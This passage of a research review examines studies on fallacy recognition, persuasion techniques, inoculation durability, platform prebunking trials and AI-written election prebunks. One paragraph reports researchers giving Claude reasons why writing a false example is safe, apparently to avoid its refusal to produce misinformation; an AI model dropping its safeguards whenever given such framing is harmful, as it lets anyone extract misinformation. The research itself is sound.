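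### Invalid but still believable

The most direct comparison between judging an argument and believing its conclusion comes from the psychology of logic. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, showed students short arguments and asked about each one either whether the conclusion followed from the premises or whether it was believable, given what they knew of the world. Some of the arguments looked valid but were not:

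*If John is hungry, then he has eaten too little. John has eaten too little. So John is hungry.*

John might have eaten too little because he is ill and has no appetite. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Most untrained people accept the argument, but they reject an equally invalid version that ends "So John is full", because its conclusion clashes with the premises instead of echoing them. The difference in acceptance rates shows how strongly an argument's appearance affects people. The researchers varied the believability of the conclusions separately, so believability could not produce this difference.

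Students judged one set of arguments, took a lesson on which forms are valid, and then judged another set. In the first experiment, 202 students averaged only 67% on the test at the end of the lesson. For the second experiment, the researchers simplified the lesson and told students to reach 90% on the test, repeating the lesson up to three times if necessary. Its 130 students averaged 90%.

When judging logic, students accepted the matching arguments 93 percentage points more often than the clashing ones before the better lesson, and 21 points more often afterwards. The gap in judgements of believability did not shrink and may have grown by about 12 points, though that could be chance. In the first experiment, the believability gap fell only from 46 to 37 points, which could also be chance.

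This is partly to be expected, because the instructions told students to judge believability from general knowledge, and a person can consistently think that an argument is invalid and that its conclusion is likely. But if students had followed those instructions, the form of the argument should not have affected believability. They had just learned that this form does not prove its conclusion, and had shown on a test that they understood, yet they still found conclusions more believable when the premises echoed them.

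Ghasemi and colleagues attribute this to a quick habit of checking whether the parts of an argument match, which they think operates separately from logical reasoning. In an exploratory analysis, a single sense of argument strength could not account for both kinds of judgement. The students judged artificial three-line arguments about people they had no opinions on, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a political speech. But if the habit also operates there, teaching people to recognise a fallacy will correct their judgement of the argument more than it changes what they believe afterwards.

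### Techniques that do not persuade

Lessons on manipulation techniques also assume that the techniques persuade people. If a technique does not make people believe a claim, recognising it cannot make them believe the claim any less. Hendrik Bruns, Alexia Gaudeul and Hannah Nohlen tested this assumption in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (November 2026).

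The 5,121 participants in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland each read eight short statements about climate change, four true and four false. Three statements were plain, and the other five each used one of seven persuasion techniques. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the claim on a six-point scale. Later they rated how convincing they had found each statement, so the two ratings can be compared.

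The techniques lowered agreement by about 0.10 points on average compared with a plain statement. Agreement fell by 0.15 points for true claims and by 0.04 points for false claims, though the drop for false claims was not significant. The table shows the change for each technique. The figures for false claims are the sum of the study's estimate for true claims and its estimate of the difference between true and false claims.

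| Technique | What the text did | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | Said that climate experts confirm the claim | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.17 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Allowed only two options, or none but one | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Bandwagon | Said that nearly everyone agrees | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Casting doubt | Questioned the knowledge of those who disagree | −0.11 | −0.05 (not significant) |
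| Loaded language | Used emotive words such as "foolish" | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Name-calling | Called opponents "wannabe-experts" or paid lobbyists | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | Closed the discussion with "It's that simple" | −0.25 | −0.19 |

Only appeals to authority and the black-and-white fallacy made people agree more with false claims. Name-calling also had a significantly different effect on true and false claims, but only because it lowered agreement with true claims more.

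Participants also lowered their ratings of the messages more than their agreement with the claims. Name-calling reduced agreement with true claims by 0.35 points, but it reduced how convincing people found the messages making those claims by 0.62. Many readers evidently disliked how someone made a point but changed their minds less about the point itself.

These results limit what some lessons can achieve. A false claim was already less believable with insults than without them, so a lesson on insults would have had little harm to prevent. Two of the videos by Roozenbeek's team, on emotional language and ad hominem attacks, cover techniques similar to the ones that backfired here, while their video on false dichotomies covers one that worked.

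Even when a technique does persuade people, teaching them to resist it may have little effect. A lesson that completely removed the benefit false claims got from citing experts would lower agreement with those claims by 0.17 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap in agreement between plain true claims and plain false ones was seven times as large.

Lessons could also do harm. People already agree less with a true claim when it comes with insults or slogans, and teaching them to look out for these might lower their agreement further. Bruns's team recommends teaching people about the appeal to authority, the black-and-white fallacy and name-calling, but shares the sceptics' worry that more vigilance might cause general distrust. The study did not train anyone, so it cannot show how large that harm would be.

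The experiment probably underestimates persuasion in real life. The researchers added stock phrases to short texts, which made them longer (65 words on average instead of 42) and harder to understand, although the negative effect remained after adjusting for difficulty. A skilled persuader would choose a technique to suit the claim and the audience, and would add evidence and credentials. Belief in climate change was also high in all five countries, so the results may not apply to subjects on which people have no settled view. A technique can also help a false claim reach more people without making it more believable. Bruns and colleagues cite research showing that negative language gets more clicks on online news.

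### When emotion hides the flaw

If missing a fallacy made an argument persuasive, then hiding the fallacy better should make the argument much more convincing. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*. They took 200 short arguments from educational websites, covering five types of fallacy, and had four LLMs rewrite them to stir up emotions without changing the reasoning. One argument claimed that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them, and a model added a sentence inviting readers to imagine the joy of watching them dart around the room.

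The models used three methods: adding a personal story, adding a vivid mental picture, and swapping in emotionally loaded words. Three people then read each of the 1,000 originals and rewritten versions. They chose a fallacy or "none" from a list, named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

Emotional wording made the fallacies harder to identify. People's F1 score, which combines how many cases of each fallacy they caught with how often their labels were right, fell by 14.5%, from 0.56 for the original arguments to about 0.48 for the emotionally rewritten ones. The share of arguments in which people saw any fallacy fell from about 91% to 86%. Yet the rewritten arguments were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals.

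Across the three methods, how well the wording hid a fallacy also did not determine how well the argument persuaded. Loaded words and personal stories damaged detection almost equally, with scores of 0.47 each, but arguments with added stories were somewhat more convincing than the originals, while arguments with loaded words were slightly less convincing.

Readers found arguments much more convincing when they saw no fallacy in them, at 0.9 standard deviations above the average. Spotting a fallacy may make an argument less convincing, or people may look less hard for flaws in arguments they already like. The researchers did not randomly assign who would spot a fallacy, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

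Readers who reported fear or sadness were worse at identifying fallacies and found the arguments more convincing. Readers who reported enjoyment also found the arguments more convincing, but they were the best at identifying fallacies. Chen and colleagues suggest that enjoyment may make people more open to a claim without impairing their judgement, while fear and sadness persuade by impairing it. These findings are also correlational, and only about half of the ratings mentioned any emotion.

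The study probably could not detect persuasion well, because the arguments were textbook examples, the readers knew that their task was to find fallacies, and 59% of ratings were "not convincing at all". People are less suspicious when they meet an emotional appeal in a fundraising letter or a campaign advertisement. The experiment also cannot test whether emotional wording makes people wrongly reject sound arguments, because all 200 original arguments were fallacious.

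### Good arguments that look like fallacies

Several forms of argument commonly listed as fallacies are also ordinary ways of giving good reasons, yet some of the studies above treat an argument's form as the sign that it misleads. Bruns's team, for example, defined an appeal to authority as calling a claim true simply because a valid expert says so, with no other evidence. Most people have no better grounds for thinking that smoking causes cancer or that the Earth is billions of years old.

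The 97% figure in Cook's first experiment is an appeal to expert authority, and it raised estimates of scientific agreement more than any other text. A reader who had learned that citing scientists is a trick might have rejected it. That reader would also reject the petition, but could not tell that the 97% figure is a much better appeal to authority.

The difference is how much an endorsement depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose a reader thinks a scientific claim is as likely to be true as false, and the chance that nearly all specialists in the field endorse it is 90% if it is true and 10% if it is false. Learning that they endorse it should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 90%. Now suppose an organiser with more than ten million science graduates to draw on has a 95% chance of finding 31,000 to sign a petition if its claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Learning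 about the petition should raise the estimate only from 50% to about 51%. The reader learns from both messages that many scientists agree, but only the consensus of specialists is strong evidence.

Appeals to emotion raise the same difficulty. Computer scientists who build fallacy detectors often list them as fallacies, but Chen's team objects that an emotion can be justified. Fear, for example, is reasonable if the danger is real and about as great as the feeling suggests, as it is when one's house is on fire. *Bad Vaxx* teaches players to be wary of emotional storytelling, which is useful when a post presents one frightening case as proof that vaccines are dangerous. But a parent's true account of a child who nearly died of measles is also an emotional story, and the risk it describes is real.

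Other forms work in the same way:

- **Two options.** Sometimes there really are only two. A parliament either ratifies a treaty or does not.
- **Attacks on the speaker.** These are irrelevant to an argument that stands on its own, but they matter when the case depends on the speaker's word. Cook's lesson on fake experts questions people's credentials, which Bruns's team would probably have classed as casting doubt, and it is fair because the petition offers little except credentials.
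- **Both sides of a dispute.** Presenting them is good journalism when the evidence is divided, and becomes false balance only when it is not.
- **Affirming the consequent.** This is invalid as proof, but someone who has eaten too little is more likely to be hungry than someone who has not.

Hruschka and Appel based their lesson on the approach of the philosopher Douglas Walton, who deals with this by attaching questions to each form of argument instead of banning it. If the questions have good answers, the argument is strong. Hruschka and Appel illustrate this with a 2015 speech in which Donald Trump said that if Ford built a plant in Mexico, illegal immigrants would drive the cars over the border and probably end up stealing them. Arguing from consequences is a normal way to discuss a decision. The question is what evidence shows that these consequences would follow, and Trump gave none,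 so his argument is a slippery slope. A forecast that a new factory would increase lorry traffic has the same form, but there could easily be good evidence for it.

A reader judging an appeal to experts would ask whether these people are experts on the subject, whether others in the field agree with them, and whether they have looked at the evidence. The petition does not meet the first of these criteria.

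Answering these questions takes more than recognising a label, because the reader has to know something about the subject or be willing to look it up. Lessons on techniques were meant partly to remove that need. An AI tutor for fallacies could help by supplying the missing facts along with the question.

Studies rarely test whether people can make this distinction. Hruschka and Appel's test had twelve fallacious arguments and three sound ones, which served as filler, and students earned points for the fallacies they caught. A student who called every argument fallacious would have lost no points on that part of the test, although students also had to explain what was wrong, which is harder to guess. In the *Bad Vaxx* experiments, the non-manipulative posts used none of the four techniques, so players did not have to decide when an emotional story or an appeal to expertise is a good reason.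 A better test would pair the petition with the 97% figure, or an unrepresentative horror story with a representative one, and measure whether the lesson lowers belief in the first without lowering belief in the second.

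## How long protection lasts and whether it works outside the laboratory

A lesson can help people only if they remember it when they see a misleading message, which may be weeks later, while they are thinking about something else. Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes, in a survey that asked them to judge one post after another. Researchers have since tried longer delays, and a few have run their lessons on real social media platforms.

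### Forgetting or losing interest

If protection depends on the sense of threat in McGuire's theory, it should fade as that feeling wears off and people lose their motivation to resist. More simply, people may forget what they learned. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations. A new warning should restore lost motivation, but people who have forgotten the lesson need to hear it again.

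The explanations also predict different timing. McGuire expected protection to grow for a few days before it shrank. If protection instead depends on memory, most of the loss should come early, because people forget fastest at the start.

### Text, game and video over a month

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans. In the first, participants read a text that stated the scientific consensus on climate change and refuted the petition against it. They then saw the petition either the same day or about 8 or 29 days later, and estimated how many climate scientists agree. The second experiment used *Bad News* and measured how reliable players found misleading posts. The other three used the video on emotional language, mostly in a version cut to 30 seconds.

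Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. Those in the text group read the same text again, and those in the game group played a five-minute version with a new scenario. The table shows the effects compared with a control group, in standard deviations. The video figures come from the last experiment.

| Treatment | Same day | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
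|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the climate petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days, then about a quarter of what remained over the next three weeks. This decline roughly follows a forgetting curve, with no sign of the early growth that McGuire expected.

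The text's effect probably lasted longer than the game's because people had less to remember. Anyone who remembered the figure of 97% could answer the question, whereas *Bad News* players had to remember six techniques and recognise them in posts they had never seen. The written format itself doesn't seem to be the reason. Maertens and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the text and the game both taught techniques, and the text's effect faded faster.

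The later figures are uncertain because so many people dropped out. In the text and game experiments, nearly half of the participants due to return after a month did not, and in the video experiment 60% were missing by the end. The game experiment finished with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, too few to distinguish a small lasting effect from no effect. The game experiment also used only ratings of misleading posts, so some of the effect that faded may have been general distrust.

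### Is memory the cause?

Participants took a quiz on the lesson's content and rated their motivation to resist misinformation. Compared with a single dose, boosters raised quiz scores by 0.74 standard deviations for the text and 0.54 for the game, but did not change motivation. In the statistical models, memory of the lesson was the most consistent predictor of resistance.

The last video experiment tested the two explanations more directly. One group saw a booster video that used emotional music and warned about manipulative content without explaining how it works. A second group saw a booster that repeated the explanation without the warning or the music. A third group saw the original video again. After 29 days, the effect was 0.26 with the warning, 0.44 with the repeated explanation, 0.25 with a second viewing of the original and 0.23 with no booster.

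This favours memory, but not decisively. The warning video did not make people feel more motivated, so its failure shows little about what extra motivation would do. Memory of the lesson, as measured by the quiz, doesn't fully explain the results either. Repeating the original video raised quiz scores slightly more than the explanation video did (0.33 against 0.27), yet it preserved much less of the effect. In the text experiment, the booster greatly improved recall, but its advantage over a single reading was not significant for estimates of scientific agreement. People may remember facts about a lesson without being ready to use it.

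The conversations that Costello and colleagues used to debunk conspiracy theories had more lasting effects, with no significant loss after two months. One plausible reason is that people have to recall a lesson about manipulation each time they need it, whereas someone who has given up a belief doesn't need to remember why. However, Costello's participants also rated their belief straight after the conversation, and this kind of immediate test affects how long the effects last.

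### When the test is part of the treatment

The video's effect of 0.23 after a month may partly reflect practice, because everyone in that experiment had also judged a set of posts on the first day. Earlier experiments in the series avoided this by testing different people at each delay. Maertens and colleagues report that, without a booster, the effects of both the game and the video stopped being statistically significant within two weeks.

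Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, tested whether the practice of rating posts right after a lesson makes its protection last longer. Participants watched an inoculation video, and some of them rated posts immediately afterwards. Two days later, those who had taken the immediate test were still better than the control group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, by 0.42 standard deviations. Those who had only watched the video were no better than the control group, with a difference of 0.01. A second experiment, using an inoculation game, gave very similar results and suggested that the test worked by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

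The groups had only about 120 people each, so an effect of up to about 0.25 could have remained after two days without being detected. Even so, a follow-up that retests people who took a test on the first day will tend to overstate how long a lesson lasts for people who didn't. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude in the American Psychological Association's consensus statement that effects last at least a week, and three months or more with reminders. That may be true of people who have practised, but someone who sees a prebunking advertisement before a music video normally goes on to the video without practising.

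Capewell and colleagues argue that people must actively rehearse and apply a lesson for it to last. A campaign could therefore add a few practice questions after its video at little cost, though this would only help if viewers were willing to answer them.

### Four tests on real platforms

Researchers have tried to measure prebunking, or something close to it, on four platforms. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of their videos as YouTube advertisements. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025, *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*) showed one of those videos to Twitter (now X) users. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*) made a new 19-second video for Instagram. In South Africa, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025, *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*) sent people fact-checks over WhatsApp for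 six months.

| Platform | How the researchers formed the groups | Who saw the treatment | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | People who saw the advertisement, against users with similar demographics who did not; not a random split | The whole treated group | Naming the technique in one headline, within 24 hours | About 5 points more correct answers |
| Twitter/X | 967,640 accounts, most of them in matched groups for a prebunking or a control video | About 7.5%, and nobody knows which | Emotional language and unreliable links in people's posts | No consistent change |
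| Instagram | 375,597 users aged 18–34 for the video; a control group chosen by month of birth | Only people who watched at least half of it counted as treated | Choosing one of two labels for a headline | 59.6% correct against 38.2%; after five months, 66.4% against 44.0% |
| WhatsApp | 8,947 people, assigned at random | Mostly those who could earn money by learning the content | Survey questions on belief, sharing and behaviour | Discernment up by 0.06 standard deviations |

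### Recognising a technique on YouTube and Instagram

Roughly 967,000 people watched one of the two YouTube videos. Within a day, a random 30% of them saw a headline and a four-option question about which manipulation technique, if any, it contained. Roozenbeek and colleagues collected 22,632 answers, about half from the control group.

The researchers measured the result with Cohen's *h*, which compares two percentages and adjusts for how close they are to 0 or 100. The overall effect was 0.09, just short of the 0.10 they had set in advance as the smallest effect they would consider interesting. If about half the control group answers correctly, an *h* of 0.09 is a gain of between four and five percentage points. The effect was larger for the video on false dichotomies (0.13) than for the one on emotional language (0.05). It also varied by headline, from almost nothing for one to 0.21, or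 about ten points, for another about improving education or dealing with street crime.

The University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* presents the average gain of 5% more favourably, by comparing it with YouTube advertising, which typically raises brand awareness by no more than 1%. It reports that users answered an average of about 18 hours after watching, and quotes van der Linden as saying that the inoculation "appears to have stuck". Eighteen hours is too soon to support that, because Capewell's team found no effect after two days in people who had not practised.

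The European Union campaign that followed was far larger. *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, a report by Moonshot, one of the organisations behind the campaign, puts its reach at over 120 million people and estimates that at least 1.5 million of them, a little over 1%, became better at recognising manipulation tactics. The main experimental evidence for these videos comes from surveys by Biddlestone and colleagues. In those surveys, the shortest versions taught people the names of techniques but mostly did not change how they judged posts.

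The Instagram result looks much stronger. The video warned of emotional manipulation and used an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", as its weakened example. Between one and ten days later, users saw a headline in a poll and chose whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Each group gave 403 answers, and the treated group was 21 points more accurate. Five months later the gap was 22 points.

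Much of that gap may come from how the two groups were selected. Only the 12% of people reached who watched at least half of the video counted as treated. The control group consisted of people born in April, July or October, whether or not they would have watched that much. People who choose to watch an advertisement about manipulation probably already know or care more about the subject. Instagram's software also shows advertisements to the users it rates most likely to respond. Less than 1% of either group answered the poll.

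The five-month result makes it more likely that the groups already differed before anyone saw the video. In controlled experiments, the effect of a single video shrinks within days or weeks, but here the gap did not shrink at all, as would be expected if it had existed beforehand. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest instead that a lesson on one technique is easy to remember, although they acknowledge that more motivated users may have answered the second poll.

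The poll was also a weak measure. Instagram allows one question with two answers, and only 38% of the control group answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. The rest chose "false dilemma", perhaps because the question confused them. The treated users had recently watched an example of fearmongering and may have picked the familiar idea. Without a harmless headline for comparison, the poll could not show whether they would have given the same answer about any alarming story.

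Even if the video caused the whole difference, its effect on the whole audience would be small. If the 88% who watched less than half learned nothing, a gain of 21 points among the rest averages about 2.6 points across everyone the campaign reached. At the advertised rate of $8.25 per thousand showings, each person who watched at least half cost about 16 cents. That is still cheap, but the researchers give the cost as $825 for 100,000 showings. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the study, and three of its five authors work for Reality Team, which helped to run the campaign.

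### Posting on Twitter

The Twitter study is the only one of the four that looked at real posts. The researchers started with users whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation, collected their followers, and uploaded lists of accounts to Twitter's advertising system. In September 2021 and September 2022, they showed either the 30-second video on emotional language or a video about how children learn.

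The prebunking video was expected to lead people who saw it to post and retweet less angry or fearful content and fewer links to unreliable news sites. In the 2021 pilot, 0.47% of each group's tweets with links led to unreliable sites. There was no meaningful change in the larger 2022 campaign either.

Because of a privacy rule, Twitter aimed the advertisements in both campaigns at only about 30% of the accounts on each list and filled the remaining places with users it considered similar. About a quarter of those it aimed at watched the video, so at most 7.5% of the people whose posts the researchers analysed had seen it. Some people in the control group may have seen it too. If the video had cut angry retweets by 10% among its viewers, the average for the treated group would have fallen by only 0.75%. The experiment could hardly have detected an effect that small, so it is poor evidence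 that the video doesn't work.

The data are more useful as a warning about how to read other field studies, because the results changed with the time window and the statistical method. The researchers compared each group's retweets before and after the campaign, using windows of several lengths. Over the whole period, the changes in most emotions differed significantly between the groups. Over a day or two, some emotions rose and others fell, with no pattern that the video could explain. Over a single hour on each side, almost all the differences disappeared. A different statistical method, applied to the first 72 hours, suggested that the treated group had retweeted slightly more anger and sadness.

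Since hardly anyone in the data had seen the video, these results are probably noise. A researcher who had tried only one time window could have reported a significant success or a significant failure, depending on the window. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that other studies have chosen such windows arbitrarily, and recommend choosing the window in advance, based on how fast the effect is known to fade.

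They also doubt that a short video could change sharing by much, even if every user watched it. It can only affect people who share misleading content by mistake, because those who share it for political reasons or out of habit will not stop when they learn that it is misleading. People who share by mistake must also watch the video, learn from it, and, before they forget the lesson, see a misleading post they would otherwise have shared. If a fifth of those who share such content do so by mistake, a quarter of these watch the video, and half of the viewers see such a post in time, the video could influence one sharer in forty. These fractions are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the number of people affected shrinks when several plausible conditions must all be met.

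An earlier success is also hard to interpret, because people who took a quiz called *Spot the Troll* retweeted less of everything for a week. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that the quiz may have made them less sure which content to trust, which would be the general distrust that sceptics fear.

### A simulated feed

*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated feed, so the researchers knew exactly who had seen the video. Across four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through part of a feed of posts they could like and share, watched either the full emotional language video or a neutral one, and then scrolled on. They could not skip the video, and nobody asked them to look for manipulation.

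The researchers varied how realistic the feed was. When it contained real tweets, the video had almost no effect on how long people looked at emotional posts or whether they liked or shared them. When the feed contained posts on all five techniques that Roozenbeek's team had written for their laboratory experiments, the video did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative ones. The video reduced sharing, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when every post came from the set on emotional language.

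The experiments with real tweets are not a fair test of the lesson, because a tweet can be emotional without being manipulative. The feed with all five techniques is better evidence, since its emotional posts were written to manipulate and the same material had worked in the laboratory. Viewers seem able to find emotional manipulation when a researcher asks about it or when they are shown nothing else, but they don't seem to notice it unprompted among other posts.

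That also weakens the evidence from YouTube and Instagram. The studies on both platforms delivered the lesson in a natural setting but then asked users directly which technique a headline contained. Wang and colleagues argue that a video that fails in a simulated feed is unlikely to do better in a real one, where people pay less attention, but they measured only engagement, not belief.

### Six months of fact-checks

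If the effects of a single lesson fade, the obvious response is to keep teaching. The longest programme so far, by Bowles and colleagues, used regular fact-checks rather than inoculation videos. Every two weeks, Africa Check sent the treatment groups three fact-checks of claims circulating in South Africa, mostly false ones about politics and health. Some people received one-sentence summaries with links, and others received four- to eight-minute podcasts. One version of the podcast acknowledged that fear and concern for relatives can lead anyone to believe a rumour. A control group received no fact-checks.

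Bowles and colleagues expected the fact-checks to debunk particular claims and, over time, to teach people how false claims work. They tested the second effect at the end of the six months, using claims that Africa Check had not covered during the programme. Participants were slightly better at telling two true stories from two false ones (by 0.06 standard deviations) and more sceptical of four conspiracy theories (by 0.11), such as the idea that vaccines contain microchips. They told the stories apart better because they doubted the false ones more, and their belief in the true ones did not fall consistently. They also trusted social media less, but not radio or television news.

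Those gains occurred among people who could earn money by answering a monthly quiz on the fact-checks. Participants who received the same fact-checks but a quiz on popular culture showed little improvement, because most of them gave the fact-checks much less attention. Recipients clicked only about 11% of the links in the text messages. Total payments averaged only 155 rand (about $10) over the six months, but a public campaign is unlikely to pay its audience at all. People who had been paid were more likely to ask for further fact-checks after the payments stopped.

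The short text messages worked as well as the podcasts or better, and only the texts led people to report taking more precautions against COVID-19, by 0.16 standard deviations. Participants did not change where they got their news or check stories more often. Those who received the texts and those who received the more sympathetic podcast said they shared less of what they saw on social media, by 0.11 standard deviations. The question was about sharing in general, so the answers do not show whether they had become more selective. Nearly half of those who enrolled did not reach the final survey, though the dropout rate was about the same in every group.

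The programme is better evidence that repeated fact-checks help than that protection lasts. Participants took the final survey at the end of the six months, so nobody knows how quickly the gains would have faded once the messages stopped. No group received just one batch of fact-checks, so it is also unclear how much the repetition added.

### How far the field evidence reaches

Field evidence suggests that inoculation videos help people recognise a manipulation technique, and the most credible estimate is a gain of about five points on YouTube, measured within a day of viewing. None of the three platform tests measured whether viewers became less likely to believe a misleading claim or accept a misleading argument. The only one that measured sharing reached too few people to show whether the videos affected it. The South African programme changed some beliefs, but it involved fact-checks,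 payment and six months of contact.

Campaign planners who want to predict larger effects therefore have to fill in the missing steps with assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022 and used the YouTube result to estimate how prebunking would affect retweeting. In the simulation, engagement fell modestly, users spread their attention over slightly fewer accounts, and the separation between opposing audiences stayed the same. Switching users to a chronological feed did more to reduce that separation. The prebunking estimate assumes that the lesson lasts a month and that people who recognise a technique share less of the content that uses it. Capewell's results are evidence against the first assumption for viewers who don't practise,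 and Wang's are evidence against the second.

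## Whether AI can write prebunks that work

An LLM can draft a prebunk against a new rumour in seconds, which matters most during an election campaign, when rumours appear faster than people can answer them.

Calling such a prebunk "AI-generated" mixes up three separate claims: that text written by an LLM works as well as text written by a person, that a conversation with an LLM works better than an article, and that a message tailored to each reader works better than one message for everyone. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

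### One template for five election myths

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, compare their method to the platform behind mRNA vaccines, where the structure stays the same and only the target changes. They gave an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same instructions for every myth, along with a persuasive article promoting the myth and facts about election security from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US government body. The instructions explained inoculation and gave reasons why inventing a false example for this purpose is safe, presumably because companies train their models to refuse to write misinformation.

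The model had to produce a warning, a false news story of two or three sentences, and a detailed refutation. The story had to be emotional and exaggerated, but without real names or exact numbers, so that the protection would apply widely. The refutation had to put numbers in context and point out tactics such as grainy video or complicated-looking analysis.

The prebunk on voter rolls, for example, followed its warning with an invented report that more than 10,000 registered voters in "Midwest State" were at least 150 years old. The model's explanation was that registration systems often fill in a placeholder such as 1 January 1900 when a birth date is missing, and that 2,000 unusual entries among five million voters would be only 0.04%.

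The other four myths were that widespread voter fraud had swung elections, that someone had hacked voting technology, that changes in the count after election night were a sign of fraud, and that certain voting methods or machines existed to make fraud possible. In August 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 4,293 registered American voters to one of the five myths. Participants read either the prebunk or a placebo article about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read a lightly edited article from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that promoted the myth. They rated their belief in the myth from 0 to 10 before reading anything, right after reading, and again at least a week later.

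The placebo was also a kind of inoculation. The model had based it on a prebunk, so it presented exaggerated claims about empty city centres, refuted them and told readers to be wary of sensational stories. Because both groups received this general advice, any difference between them comes from the election content.

### What the prebunks prevented

The Breitbart articles persuaded people who had read the placebo, raising their average belief in the assigned myth from 4.89 to 5.32. Among people who had read a prebunk, average belief fell from 4.85 to 4.78. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Linegar and colleagues estimate that the prebunks lowered belief by 0.55 points. The effect went in the same direction for Democrats, independents and Republicans.

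The prebunk's effect also depended on how persuasive the Breitbart article was. The article on voter rolls raised belief by about one point in the placebo group and by 0.05 in the prebunked group. After the article about changes in the count, belief in the placebo group fell slightly, so the prebunk had no increase to prevent.

By the second survey the overall effect had shrunk to 0.17 points, mainly because the influence of the Breitbart articles had faded even without a prebunk. Returning members of the placebo group rated the myth only 0.05 points higher than they had at the start, while the prebunked group was still about 0.1 below its starting point. Nobody read a second misleading article at that stage, so the experiment can't show whether a week-old prebunk would still protect people against a new attack, which is what McGuire's delayed tests measured.

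The article about hacking is a good example of a misleading argument. Its author quoted computer security researchers, news reports and a federal judge who had warned that new voting machines were vulnerable, but never wrote that anyone had changed an election result. Even so, the share of the placebo group who rated the hacking myth above 5 rose from 40.6% to 46.6%. In the prebunked group, it fell from 45.4% to 40.0%. Part of the model's refutation addressed the step from "could be hacked" to "was hacked", citing CISA's statements that there was no evidence that manipulation had affected any outcome.

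The team calls its method generalisable, but all five myths concerned American elections, and the team instructed the model to stress how rare voter fraud is. The Breitbart articles were also mostly about the 2020 election, which fact-checkers and officials had discussed for years before the model's training ended. A day-old rumour, about which little is known, would be a harder test. The CISA page that supplied the facts has since gone offline.

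### A second test in the last days of the campaign

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tried the approach again on 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election. This time GPT-4o wrote the material. About one participant in ten read an article, and the rest talked to a chatbot.

The topic was voter fraud for half the participants and voter rolls for the other half. The voter fraud claims were that non-citizens' votes could swing results in Arizona and Nevada, and the voter roll claims were about dead "ghost" voters and voters listed as 150 years old. For each topic, the article and the chatbot presented the same arguments. The placebo, also an article or a chat, covered making a plan to vote and laws that stop people with felony convictions from voting. Everyone then read two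 short, real articles that made the false claims about their topic.

The chatbot followed a script, which three LLM agents carried out. One classified the user's message, for example as a question, a disagreement or an attempt to make the chatbot misbehave. A second decided whether to move to the next step, and a third wrote the reply. The chatbot first offered a refresher on claims of election fraud, then went through the two rumours in turn, and finally asked whether the user now thought about them differently.

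The table shows the prebunks' effects relative to the placebo in both experiments, in points on a 0-to-10 scale. The October figures combine the article and the chatbot.

| Outcome | August, straight afterwards | August, second survey | October, straight afterwards | October, second survey (after the vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the targeted rumour | −0.55 | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.19 | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

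In October, the false articles raised belief in the placebo group by only 0.19 points, compared with 0.43 in August, so the prebunks had a smaller increase to prevent. Belief among prebunked participants fell 0.13 points below its starting level.

About a third of the randomised participants did not finish the October survey, and dropout was slightly higher in the prebunking group. Allowing for this, the researchers calculate that the immediate effect on the targeted rumour was between 0.14 and 0.48 points.

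The prebunks made people more confident that officials would count votes accurately across the country, but not significantly more confident about their own ballot or their county's. This fits the rumours, which were about other states and large totals. After the vote, the confidence of the winner's supporters changed far more than it had after any prebunk. In the researchers' model, the difference in confidence between Republicans and comparable Democrats shifted by about a point in the Republicans' favour once Donald Trump had won. A lasting prebunk effect of a tenth of a point would be hard to detect alongside a shift that large.

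### Cross-protection or a better opinion of elections

People who received a prebunk on one topic also became less likely to believe rumours about the other. The drop was 0.48 points immediately after the prebunk and 0.44 points after the election. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as cross-protection.

Taken literally, these figures mean that the prebunks worked better against rumours they never mentioned than against the ones they refuted. This is probably because the two scores are on different scales. The regression results imply that the average starting score was close to 10 for the untreated topic, compared with 4.7 for the targeted one, so the researchers seem to have added the ratings of two rumours. The fall would then be about 0.24 points per rumour, or three-quarters of the effect on the targeted rumour, which would still be a substantial spillover.

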